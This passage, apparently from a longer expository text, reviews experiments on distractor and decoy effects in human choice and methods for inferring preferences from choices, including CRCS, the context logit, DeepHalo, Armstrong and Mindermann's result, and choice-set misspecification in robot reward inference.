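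Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported the predicted effect in monkeys and people in 2013. The people chose among three snacks, and the more they valued the worst one, the less reliably they picked the better of the other two. They could choose the worst snack, unlike the distractors in the experiments that followed.

### The opposite result

A year later, Chau, Kolling and colleagues (2014), in *A neural mechanism underlying failure of optimal choice with multiple alternatives*, found that people had more difficulty choosing between two options when a third, which they could not choose, was very poor than when it was very good. Participants saw two or three bars on a screen. Each bar's colour showed how much it might pay, and its slant showed the chance of payment. When there were three bars, coloured frames appeared after a tenth of a second to mark two as available and the third as off limits.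 Participants then had about a second and a half to choose.

The researchers had predicted this result from an *attractor model* of decision-making, in which each option, including the distractor, has its own pool of neurons. The neurons in a pool excite one another, and all the pools excite a shared group of inhibitory neurons, which reduces activity in every pool. The model chooses an option when that option's pool reaches a high level of activity. A valuable distractor increases the shared inhibition, so the pools for the available options take longer to reach that level.

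The delay improves accuracy because random fluctuations partly cancel out over time. If a simple accumulator runs four times as long, the accumulated difference between the options grows fourfold, while the typical random error only doubles.

Brain scans fitted this account in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, where the signal for the difference in value between the two available options was weaker when the distractor had a low value. Activity in part of the parietal cortex did not fit it and looked more like divisive normalisation.

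### Valuable distractors and attention

Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018), in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, tried to find out why the two studies disagreed. In four experiments with 147 people doing the bar task, they did not reliably find either effect, even though the fourth experiment copied the 2014 study's exact trial sequence. They also reanalysed the 2014 data and traced the original result to an error in a regression term that combined the distractor's value with the difficulty of the choice, and the effect disappeared when they corrected it.

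They did find that high-value distractors caused more errors overall. To see how both findings can be true, suppose that in 100 trials with a low-value distractor, someone picks the better bar 64 times and the worse bar 32 times. In the other four trials, the person picks the distractor or an empty part of the screen, or runs out of time. With a high-value distractor, the counts are 58, 29 and 13. *Relative accuracy*, the better bar's share of the choices between the two available bars, is two thirds in both cases. *Absolute accuracy*, its share of all trials, falls from 64 to 58 per cent.

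Gluth and colleagues' data had this pattern. When the distractor was more valuable, people picked it more often and ran out of time more often. The researchers attribute this to *attentional capture*, in which valuable things attract attention even when they are of no use. In an eye-tracking experiment, 23 participants looked longer at more valuable distractors, and this extra looking statistically accounted for the whole loss of absolute accuracy.

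People picked the distractor more often under time pressure. Those with a second and a half to choose picked it in 5.8 per cent of trials, compared with 0.9 per cent for those with six seconds. With six seconds, the presence of a distractor no longer reduced accuracy. Its value may still have mattered, because the effect of value did not differ significantly between the two groups.

If the distractor's only effect is to capture attention, IIA holds for the available bars, and an observer can compare them by discarding the trials in which the person chose something else. But the observer has to know which bar was unavailable. Suppose the unavailable bar (the distractor) is worth exactly as much as the better available bar, and the person picks the better bar 58 times and the distractor 6 times. An observer who thinks both were available will underestimate the distractor's utility by ln(58/6),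 or about 2.3.

Gluth and colleagues found that ordinary logit models failed whether or not they included the distractor. A model that included it as a regular option overpredicted how often people would choose it, and a model that left it out wrongly predicted no loss of absolute accuracy.

Gluth and different colleagues then repeated the 2013 snack experiment with more than 100 people. The third snack's value slowed their choices but did not affect which of the other two they preferred. In a 2020 commentary, Summerfield and Dumbalska call this a "convincing failure to replicate" the effect in humans. They add that attention would not explain the monkey results, which the new study did not challenge. The monkeys responded about ten times as fast as the people, yet the distractor affected them more.

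### Help on hard choices, harm on easy ones

Chau, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, replied that both effects are real but dominate in different kinds of choice. Their *dual-route model* runs a network with shared inhibition alongside one with divisive normalisation, and whichever reaches a decision first determines the choice. When the available options are close in value, the shared-inhibition network makes many errors, and a valuable distractor prevents enough of them to outweigh the harm from normalisation. When the options are far apart in value, the distractor has fewer errors to prevent, so the harm outweighs the benefit.

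The researchers reported this pattern in the 2014 data, in Gluth and colleagues' fourth experiment, and in a new experiment in Hong Kong. They also tested choices between losses, where the higher-valued distractor has the smaller loss and stands out less. Higher-valued distractors now made choices worse through the route by which they had previously improved them, while the normalisation effect kept its direction. The helpful effect therefore seems to depend partly on how much the distractor stands out.

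Chau and colleagues accepted that the distractor also captures attention, and found that its helpful effect was especially strong after it did. This may be because people need time to turn away from the distractor, and can keep comparing the other two options in the meantime.

Under this theory, the bias would be hard to correct for, because whether an observer should raise or lower the estimated difference between two options would depend on how large the difference is, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

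### A distractor effect without a distractor

Much of this analysis assumed that people judged each bar by its *expected value*, the payoff multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Gluth and colleagues had also tried expected utility, which allows the value of a payoff to grow less than proportionally to its size, and their results barely changed, but expected utility still multiplies that value by the probability.

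Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, tested whether the distractor caused the effects at all. They reanalysed the choices of 144 people, 21 from the 2014 study and 123 from Gluth and colleagues' experiments. Half of the trials had no distractor but used the same pairs of available bars as the other half. Cao and Tsetsos assigned each distractor's value to the matching trials without one. Participants did not see this *notional distractor* when choosing, so its value should not have predicted their choices.

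The value of a notional distractor predicted accuracy in nearly the same way as the value of a real one. People seemed to choose better when the notional distractor had a high value, especially on hard trials. Wong, Bongioanni and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style* and got coefficients of 0.084 for real distractors and 0.069 for notional ones, which did not differ significantly.

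The way the researchers chose the trials in 2014 explains this. They drew sets of bars at random, and redrew them until the distractor's expected value was only weakly related to the difference in expected value between the other two bars. Everyone saw the same sets, so any other accidental pattern in them could not average out across participants. One such pattern matters if people add payoff and probability instead of multiplying them.

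Cao and Tsetsos illustrate this with two pairs of gambles. The last column below applies the logit rule to 10 times the sum of payoff and probability.

| Available gambles | Difference in expected value | Difference in payoff plus probability | Share choosing the better gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 with a 90% or 80% chance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 73% |
| £0.50 with a 50% or 30% chance | 0.10 | 0.20 | 88% |

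Suppose that the first pair usually appears beside a poor distractor and the second beside a good one. An analyst who assumes that people choose by expected value will think the two choices are equally hard. When accuracy rises from 73 per cent on the first pair to 88 per cent on the second, the analyst will attribute the rise to the distractor, although people would have chosen the same way without it. In the actual trials, the distractor's value relative to the better bar had a correlation of 0.31 with the difference between the two options' averages of payoff and probability, and the correlation was 0.52 on hard trials.

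An observer who assumes the wrong utility function can therefore mistake the error for an effect of the third option. From the two pairs above, the observer would infer a utility difference of 1 when the distractor is poor and 2 when it is good, and might build an elaborate model of how distractors alter preferences. The observer can avoid this mistake by looking at how people choose between the same two options when the third is absent. Some data sets do not allow this check, such as that of the Hong Kong experiment, which had no trials without a distractor.

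Adding also explained the choices on trials without a distractor better than expected value did, with or without normalisation. It outperformed the dual-route model, expected utility and prospect theory, a model of how people distort payoffs and probabilities. But Cao and Tsetsos suggest that people tend to multiply payoffs and probabilities when they see explicit numbers, and add them when they have to read them from features such as colour and slant.

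When the researchers replaced expected values with additive ones, a more valuable distractor still made people slightly worse at choosing between the other two bars, as normalisation predicts. The evidence is thin, because the p-value was 0.024 before correction for multiple tests, and 0.065 when they measured the distractor's value relative to the better bar.

### Shrinking the attributes that lose

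Even this small effect may come from the distractor's position rather than its overall value. In a model called *selective integration*, the chooser ranks the options separately on each attribute. The chooser counts the highest value on an attribute in full, reduces the middle one, and reduces the lowest at least as much, then adds up the results for each option.

Suppose A scores 8 for payoff and 4 for probability, while B scores 4 and 8. With equal weights on the two attributes, A and B tie when they are the only options. Now suppose there is also a distractor that scores 7 and 3, slightly worse than A on both, and the chooser cuts the middle value on each attribute by 30 per cent and the lowest by 60 per cent. A ranks first on payoff and second on probability, so its total is 8 + 2.8 = 10.8. B ranks last on payoff and first on probability, so its total is 1.6 + 8 = 9.6.

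If the distractor scores 9 and 5 instead, it beats A on both attributes. A's total drops to 5.6 + 1.6 = 7.2, while B's stays at 9.6. The inferior distractor helps A, as in the attraction effect, and the superior one hurts it.

The 144 participants showed much the same pattern. Inferior distractors made people more likely to choose whichever available bar they resembled. Superior distractors made people less likely to choose the better bar when they were close to it, but had no clear effect when they were close to the worse bar. The effects were strongest around the better bar, so they did not cancel out, and on average people chose less accurately when the distractor was superior. An analyst who looked only at the distractor's overall value would see a small harmful effect and might mistake it for normalisation.

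Selective integration fitted the choices better than normalisation, the dual-route model or the adaptive gain model, which Dumbalska and colleagues had used to explain decoy effects in choices between houses. Cao and Tsetsos do not rule out that normalisation also operates.

Shrinking the losing values may be useful because it exaggerates the differences between options, which makes them harder to confuse when adding up their values is noisy. Participants whose choices were more random shrank the losing values more.

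### Disrupting the parietal cortex

If the parietal cortex normalises values and prefrontal areas produce the helpful effect, disrupting the parietal cortex should make valuable distractors more helpful. Kohl, Wong and colleagues tested this in 31 people in *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023). They applied magnetic pulses on a third of the trials in the bar task. In some sessions they targeted the parietal region where the 2014 scans had suggested normalisation, and in others they targeted a nearby visual area as a control.

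Pulses to the parietal region made the distractor's effect more positive, but only when the distractor appeared on the side of the screen opposite the stimulated hemisphere. That fits the anatomy, because neurons in this region respond mostly to the opposite side of space. The evidence is not strong, since the interaction between target area, stimulation and side had a p-value of 0.044.

On trials without pulses, Kohl and colleagues again found that valuable distractors helped on hard choices and hurt on easy ones. That result is open to Cao and Tsetsos's objection, because the analysis assumes expected value. The objection applies less to the effect of the pulses, because an accidental pattern in the trials should distort the results equally with and without pulses, unless the pulses also change how people combine payoff and probability.

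Studies of brain damage also support this. According to Wong and colleagues, the harmful effect is more prominent in people and monkeys with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex. But normalisation may not apply to every kind of choice. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that it poorly describes how people represent values in tasks where they learn from rewards.

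### People who add and people who multiply

Wong and colleagues agree that the 144 people show no distractor effect on average, but argue that the average hides two opposite effects. They describe each person by a mixture of multiplying and adding:

U = η × (X × P) + (1 − η) × (γX + (1 − γ)P).

X is the payoff and P is the probability, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight on payoff when the person adds. The person only multiplies if η is 1 and only adds if it is 0.

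The two rules can rank the same gambles differently. For example, a long shot might have a payoff of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1, while another gamble has a payoff of 0.4 and a probability of 0.4. Multiplying payoff by probability gives 0.09 for the long shot and 0.16 for the other gamble. Adding them with equal weights gives 0.50 and 0.40, so someone who adds will prefer the long shot.

The researchers estimated η only from trials without a distractor, so that distractors could not influence it. The mixture described people's choices better than either rule alone, and the average η was 0.32. They then split the participants at that average and measured how much more the distractor's value mattered when it was really on the screen. The effect was positive among the 71 people who multiplied more (coefficient 0.105) and negative among the 73 who added more (−0.073).

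This could explain why groups of participants gave such different results, but the groups are less distinct than the names "multiplicative" and "additive" suggest. A participant with an η just above 0.32 is in the multiplicative group but still gives about two thirds of the weight to adding. Whether the effect within each group was significant also depended on the analysis. Across three further analyses, the positive effect was significant in one and the negative effect in two, although the groups differed in the same direction every time. When the researchers measured each bar's value with the mixture instead of expected value, only the negative effect stayed significant.

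Wong and colleagues suggest that adding resembles a perceptual comparison, which the parietal cortex handles and where normalisation is common. They suggest that multiplying relies on the prefrontal areas linked to the helpful effect. They base this on other brain studies, because their own analysis used only choices.

An observer who assumed expected value would see someone who adds payoff and probability, instead of multiplying them, take the long shot, and would wrongly infer a taste for risk. That error could be much bigger than the error from ignoring the distractor. In Wong and colleagues' data, raising a distractor's relative value by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of choosing the better bar by about 1.11 in the multiplicative group and 0.93 in the additive group. Such a distractor would therefore shift an observer's estimate of the utility difference by about 0.1 at most,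 compared with 0.37 for an average decoy in Huber and colleagues' experiment. The observer should first use choices without distractors to find out how the person combines payoff and probability, and only then estimate the distractor's effect.

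## Recovering preferences with a model of how people compare options

An observer who cannot remove a decoy from the menu can try to model its effect. The observer assumes that each option has a stable utility, describes how the other options change what a person with those utilities would choose, and works backwards from the choices to the utilities. This requires a theory of why the other options matter. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that decoys sway people who want the most valuable option but cannot judge values exactly.

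### Why it can pay to let a decoy count

Suppose someone knows nothing about A, B and D except that their utilities are independent draws from the same distribution. B is then better than A with probability 1/2. If the person notices that B beats D, three of the six possible rankings remain: B-A-D, B-D-A and A-B-D. B is above A in two of those three, so the probability that B is better than A rises to 2/3. The person has learned about B from D, an option they will not take, just as the diner learns from hearing about the frogs' legs.

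People usually know more than this, so Howes and colleagues give their chooser two kinds of information. The first is a rough estimate of each option's value, equal to the true value plus a random error. The second comes from comparing the options pair by pair on each attribute. The chooser notes which is higher or whether they are about equal, and is sometimes wrong. It then combines both kinds of information by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected value.

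The researchers tested the model on gambles from an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. One problem offered an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 67 per cent chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. The decoy was either a 78 per cent chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both respects, or a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both respects. In about 20 per cent of pairs of problems that differed only in the decoy, people chose the gamble that dominated the decoy both times. They chose the other gamble both times less often. With three fitted parameters, the model matched the observed rates to within 1.2 percentage points on average. It also correctly showed no effect for a control decoy that favoured neither gamble.

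If the value estimates are exact, comparisons add nothing and the decoy has no effect. As the estimates became noisier in simulations with random gambles, a chooser who used both estimates and comparisons lost less value than one who used estimates alone. Under these conditions, a person who ignored the decoy would do worse.

The benefit depends on where the options come from. The 2/3 calculation treats D as an independent draw, but a shop might create D by making a slightly worse version of B. D would then lose to B however good or bad B was, so the person would learn nothing about B from the comparison. Letting a decoy count is therefore sensible when nobody has rigged the menu, but it can mislead the same person in a decoy experiment. The person's utilities are the same in both cases, which is what matters for inferring preferences.

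The theory is less accurate when the distractor is unavailable. It predicts that an unavailable distractor that dominates B will make people less likely to choose B. One study of gambles found this, but in a study of consumer products, only 27 of 262 people reliably behaved this way, while 79 reliably did the opposite and the rest showed no clear pattern.

### Making the theory usable by an observer

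Howes and colleagues needed between one and fifty billion simulated samples to work out what their chooser would expect each gamble to be worth. They also took it as known that the chooser wanted money. An observer who does not know a person's utilities would have to repeat the work for every set the person might have.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, found a way round this. In their version, an option's utility depends on its attributes and a set of unknown weights w. The chooser picks the option x with the highest value of

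E[u(x) | estimates, comparisons, w].

Each estimate is u(x) plus an error with standard deviation σ. Each comparison results in "higher", "lower" or "about equal", and with probability ε the chooser gets one of these three answers at random.

The observer sees the options and the choice, but not the estimates or comparisons in the person's head. To find the probability of a choice, the observer must therefore average over everything the person might have perceived. For each possible perception, the observer must also work out the expected utilities by averaging over all the options that could have produced it. Neither average has a usable formula. Even three options with two attributes allow 729 patterns of comparisons, and a choice among six cars with 21 features involves 315 separate comparisons.

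De Peuter and colleagues replace each average with a neural network trained on simulated people. The first network learns to predict the true utilities from a simulated person's estimates and comparisons. Because the training penalises squared errors, the best possible prediction is the expected utility that the theory requires. The second network learns how often simulated people who rely on the first network choose each option, given the options, the weights and the noise levels. The observer can then quickly calculate how probable a real choice is under any weights, and adjust the weights until they fit the real choices.

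The researchers call the second network CRCS, for "Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate". In a test on gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the original simulation 92 per cent of the time. The method requires training on realistic option sets, and each network works for only one set size. An observer who wanted to predict choices between two houses from choices among three could reuse the weights but would have to train new networks.

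### Two simpler rivals

De Peuter and colleagues compared CRCS with two models that are closer to the logit rule. For one of these, Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare options only on the features that stand out in the current menu. In the version De Peuter and colleagues describe, these are the features on which the options vary most.

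Suppose three flats score (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) on size, light and quiet, and a tenant compares each pair only on the feature where the two differ most. The first flat beats the second on size, the second beats the third on light, and the third beats the first on quiet. The tenant's choices form a cycle, although each flat has a total score of 3. Bower and Balzano assume that someone who could rank all the options at once would use every feature, and they try to recover that ranking.

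Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the menu change how much each feature matters. In their *linear context logit*, the weights for menu S are

θ + A x̄(S),

where θ holds the basic weights, x̄(S) is the average of the options' features, and the matrix A says how each average affects each weight. The model then applies the logit rule with these adjusted weights.

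In their example, three restaurants have scores for price, speed and wine, measured relative to the average restaurant. Burger Express scores (−1, 2, −1), Steak Deluxe (1, 0, 1) and Château Caviar (1, −3, 2). A diner's basic weights on these attributes are −1, 1 and 1. Each unit of average price across the restaurants on offer lowers the weight on speed by 1 and raises the weight on wine by 1.

If the diner can choose only Burger Express or Steak Deluxe, the average price is 0, so Burger Express has a utility of 2 and Steak Deluxe has a utility of 0. The diner then chooses Steak Deluxe 12 per cent of the time. Adding Château Caviar raises the average price to 1/3. The weight on speed falls to 2/3, the weight on wine rises to 4/3, and the utilities become 1 for Burger Express, 1/3 for Steak Deluxe and −1/3 for Château Caviar. The diner now chooses Steak Deluxe 29 per cent of the time, so the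 model can violate regularity as well as IIA.

The context logit is easy to fit because its likelihood has no misleading local peaks. The likelihood for CRCS has such peaks, so De Peuter and colleagues restarted the fitting up to 50 times. But fitting the context logit does not reveal why a feature's weight changes. In one set of hotel bookings, people chose more expensive hotels when the options had more stars. Tomlinson and Benson describe such findings as correlations. People willing to spend more may search for better hotels, in which case the options they see reflect their tastes instead of changing them.

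### Predicting choices the models have not seen

De Peuter and colleagues fitted the models to four sets of human choices and tested each on choices held back from the fitting. The hotel data came from menus designed to produce attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The district data came from people judging which of two voting districts was more compact. The car data came from choices among hypothetical alternative-fuel cars, and the house data came from Dumbalska and colleagues' rental experiment. Each score below is the sum of −ln(p) over the held-back choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. "Combined" is a version of CRCS in which the weights also depend on the menu, as in the context logit.

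| Data | Options per choice | Logit rule | Salient features | Context logit | CRCS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Houses | 3 | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model did significantly better than the three older models on hotels, districts and houses, but the gains were modest. For hotels, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the actual choice was 39 per cent under the logit rule and 41 per cent under CRCS. For houses, it was 53 per cent under the logit rule and 55 per cent under the combined model.

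The context logit did best on the car data, although its lead over CRCS was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that CRCS had too little training data. Some features of each car depended on the participant, such as its price relative to their income, so the researchers could not generate realistic new menus and had to train the networks on the limited number of menus in the dataset.

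CRCS had a clearer advantage when the observer had few choices to learn from. The researchers simulated a 25-question interview with each of 75 people from the house experiment, all of whom had at least 530 recorded answers. At each step, the observer picked the menu whose answer it expected to be most informative, looked up what the person had chosen, and updated its beliefs. From the first answer onwards, both versions of CRCS predicted the person's remaining choices significantly better than the other models. The context logit has to learn every context effect from the data, while CRCS starts with several built in.

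This test measures how well the observer predicts choices that also came from menus of three. It does not directly show that the observer found the right utilities. The experiment would allow a stricter test. Participants had to find the best value for a client, so the inferred weights should count a difference in rent as much as an equal difference in what the participant thought the house was worth.

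### Do the inferred utilities match what people say?

Utilities inferred from the district data can be compared with a separate source, because small groups of people had also ranked six sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues inferred utilities from the choices between two districts, ranked the same sets by those utilities, and used *Kendall's tau* to measure how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

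| Model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | 58% |
| Salient features | 0.22 | 61% |
| Context logit | 0.29 | 64% |
| CRCS | 0.62 | 81% |
| Combined | 0.53 | 76% |

This result, the study's most striking, cannot come from correcting for a third option, because people saw only two districts at a time. Even with two options, CRCS differs from Bradley-Terry because in CRCS, winning a comparison on one attribute can make an option seem better overall. This difference may explain part of the gain.

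Another part comes from restrictions that De Peuter and colleagues placed on the more flexible models. Without these restrictions, tau was −0.17 for CRCS and −0.36 for the context logit, so both ranked the districts worse than Bradley-Terry did. The researchers suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness and that the flexible models attributed this disagreement to the wrong cause. They therefore restricted CRCS so that comparisons were almost free of error and value estimates were very noisy, which made it treat the disagreement as noise. They tuned the restrictions on one of the six rankings later used for testing, so 0.62 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data.

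The context logit predicted held-back choices better than Bradley-Terry, but without restrictions it produced a ranking that mostly contradicted what people said. Checking only the predictions would not have revealed this problem.

### Does an option have an intrinsic utility?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, make the separation between preferences and context explicit. Their neural network splits the utility of option A in menu S into

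u(A | S) = v(A) + Σ v(A; x) + Σ v(A; x, y) + ...

The first term is A's intrinsic utility. The next sum adds the effect of each other option x on A, the one after that adds the joint effect of each pair x and y, and so on. If x is a decoy that helps A, v(A; x) is positive. The compromise effect appears as a positive joint effect of two extreme options on the one between them.

The analyst decides how many orders of effect to allow. In data on San Francisco-area shopping trips, a model limited to the effects of single options and pairs fitted almost as well as one with every order. DeepHalo also predicted choices better than the logit rule. Across 275,609 hotel searches with up to 38 hotels each, it gave the chosen hotel a typical probability of 8.0 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent.

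However, Zhang and colleagues point out that choices alone do not determine the separate terms. Suppose people choose A and B equally often when those are the only options. The two may have equal intrinsic utilities, or A's may be higher by 1 while B's presence lowers A's utility by 1. An analyst can adjust the other terms so that both versions predict the same choices from every menu. The term called intrinsic therefore does not necessarily measure what the person values.

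Choices do determine *relative* effects, meaning the log odds between two options on their own and how much each addition to the menu changes them. When Ariely's students chose between *Economist* subscriptions, the log odds for the bundle were −0.75 on the short menu and rose by 2.41 when the print-only option was added.

Treating −0.75 as the real preference and 2.41 as the distortion is an assumption, because the short menu is also a context. If students learned from the print-only price that the bundle was a bargain, their choices from the longer menu would be the better guide to what they want.

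The context logit has a similar problem, because its basic weights depend on where the analyst places zero on each scale. In the restaurant example, zero is the average price. If the analyst set zero at the price of Burger Express, the basic weights would have to change from 1 on speed and 1 on wine to 2 on speed and 0 on wine to give the same predictions. An observer who took θ to be the diner's true preferences would therefore draw different conclusions about wine from the same choices, depending on the choice of zero.

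### The same behaviour fits any preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function is consistent with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce that behaviour regardless.

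More observations do not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Imagine a student who would take the web edition from the short menu and the bundle from the longer one. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| What the student values | How the student chooses |
|---|---|
| The web edition more than the bundle | Well, unless a decoy interferes |
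| The bundle more than the web edition | Well, if the print-only price is there for comparison |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |
| The web edition on the short menu and the bundle on the longer one | Perfectly |
| The reverse of that | By always taking the worst option |

Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't lead the observer to a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The last three explanations in the table are little longer than that description. A realistic explanation will probably be longer because it must also include how strong the decoy effect is, when it occurs and how it varies between people.

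Simplicity also cannot rule out that a person wants the opposite of what we think and always acts against those wishes. Reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results hold only for reasonable programming languages, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer and support this with informal arguments.

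They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Models such as CRCS can therefore still be useful, but the proof shows that their conclusions about preferences depend on such assumptions as well as on the data.

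CRCS assumes that people try to maximise expected utility and fall short only because of two kinds of noise, which rules out the student who always takes the worst option. It also assumes that the analyst has listed the right attributes and knows roughly what menus people are used to. In their tests on human choices, De Peuter and colleagues also modelled utility as a weighted sum of the attributes.

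Armstrong and Mindermann consider the broader idea that biases result from making the best use of limited mental resources. They accept that this idea could in theory tell an observer what kinds of planner to expect. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Howes and colleagues avoided having to work out people's goals by using gambles, where they could assume the goal was money. An observer trying to discover the goal cannot check the theory this way.

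Extra data can help, but only with further assumptions. The district rankings are a useful check if people's rankings reflect their preferences more accurately than their choices do. Choices from two-option menus reveal the preference that a decoy obscures, if nothing about those menus distorts the choices.

### Inferring temptation and taste together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, was an early attempt to infer biases and preferences jointly. Their model is given the route someone takes through a small map of places to eat. It considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, randomness and impatience, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the route.

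Impatience follows *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away might be worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Similarly, a walker may set out for a vegetarian café but give in to the temptation of a doughnut shop on the way.

In one test, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking a detour to the café that avoided the shop. A model without impatience infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a random error. The joint model gives a 59 per cent probability that the walker prefers the café, because someone who wanted to resist temptation would have a reason to take the detour. This probability depends on the observer's starting assumptions and rises if the observer thinks very random behaviour is less likely.

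The researchers compared this conclusion with the judgments of 50 people, and 54 per cent agreed that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Even clear agreement would show only that the model shares the judges' assumptions, and the researchers said that finding another standard was a priority.

The detour also has an explanation that involves no temptation. In another version of the test, the detour passed a closed noodle shop. Some participants suggested that the walker had set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. An observer who left the noodle shop out of the choice set because it was closed would miss that explanation.

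## Options the chooser never considered: the shopper and the peanuts

A shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack that holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a robot that watches this purchase and assumes the shopper saw both packs. It concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The plain pack was available but unnoticed, the reverse of the bar in the distractor experiments, which people could see but not choose.

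Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to value the flashy pack 2 units more than the plain one or 2 units less. If the shopper compared both packs, the purchase has a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. The robot's confidence that the shopper prefers the flashy pack should then rise from 50 to 88 per cent. But if the shopper considered only the flashy pack, the sum in the logit rule has a single term, and

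P(flashy | {flashy}) = exp(u(flashy)) / exp(u(flashy)) = 1.

This holds whatever the shopper's tastes, so the purchase is no evidence of them and the robot should keep its estimate at 50 per cent. More data makes the mistake worse. After three such purchases, a robot that wrongly assumes the shopper compared the packs each time is more than 99 per cent sure that the shopper prefers the flashy one.

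A robot that doesn't know what the shopper saw can average over the possibilities. If it assumes a 50 per cent chance that the shopper noticed the plain pack, the purchase has a probability of 0.94 under the first hypothesis and 0.56 under the second, and the robot's confidence in the first rises only to 63 per cent.

### Behaviour as a choice from an unstated set

Marketing researchers call the options a person pays attention to the *consideration set*. A robot usually has to guess this set. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, and even pressing an off button, as choices. Their approach, *reward-rational implicit choice*, uses a *grounding function* to translate each option into something the robot could do, so the robot can work out the option's reward.

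| What the person does | Assumed choice set | What an option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
| Demonstrates a path | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off, or doesn't | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
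| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the person could have brought about | The actions that could have led to that state |

The person sees the whole set of options only in the first row. An assumed set may be wrong even when it has just two options. For example, someone who has left the room has not chosen to let the robot carry on.

The same problem affects language models that learn from answers written by people, because nobody who writes an answer has considered every other answer they could have written. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard model's assumption of complete information about the available choices as a limitation.

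### Five ways to get the set wrong

Freedman and colleagues compare the person's actual choice set with the set the robot assumes. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the robot's set, because the robot would notice the error at once and could fall back on safe behaviour. They label the remaining cases with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option across both sets was available to the person, and B if only the robot's set contains it. The number is 1 if the robot's set lies inside the person's, 2 if it contains the person's, and 3 if the two only partly overlap. B1 is impossible because a robot's set that lies inside the person's has no option that the person lacks.

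Suppose a shop sells a sack, a bag, a flashy pack and a tin of peanuts, in order from best to worst value. The shopper wants good value and takes the best pack they consider. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the shopper's utilities for the four packs being 3, 2, 1 and 0 or 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last two columns show how confident the robot should be that the shopper wants good value, and how confident it becomes if it is wrong about which packs the shopper considered.

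| Class | Shopper considers | Robot assumes | Shopper takes | Confidence, right set | Confidence, assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Sack, bag, tin | Sack, bag | Sack | 94% | 73% |
| A2 | Sack, bag | Sack, bag, tin | Sack | 73% | 94% |
| A3 | Sack, bag | Sack, tin | Sack | 73% | 95% |
| B2 | Bag, tin | Sack, bag, tin | Bag | 88% | 69% |
| B3 | Flashy pack, tin | Sack, bag, flashy pack | Flashy pack | 73% | 12% |

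In A2 and A3, the robot treats the shopper as having rejected a tin they never saw, which happens to strengthen a correct conclusion. In B3, the robot becomes 88 per cent sure of the opposite of the truth.

### Tests in grids of lava

Freedman and colleagues measured these effects in simulations. A robot had up to 35 steps to cross a 20-by-20 grid from one corner to the opposite one, over squares with varying amounts of lava. The reward depended on the lava, on reaching the goal and on the number of steps. The robot was given the value of reaching the goal, but had to infer the weights on lava and steps from a path demonstrated by a simulated human.

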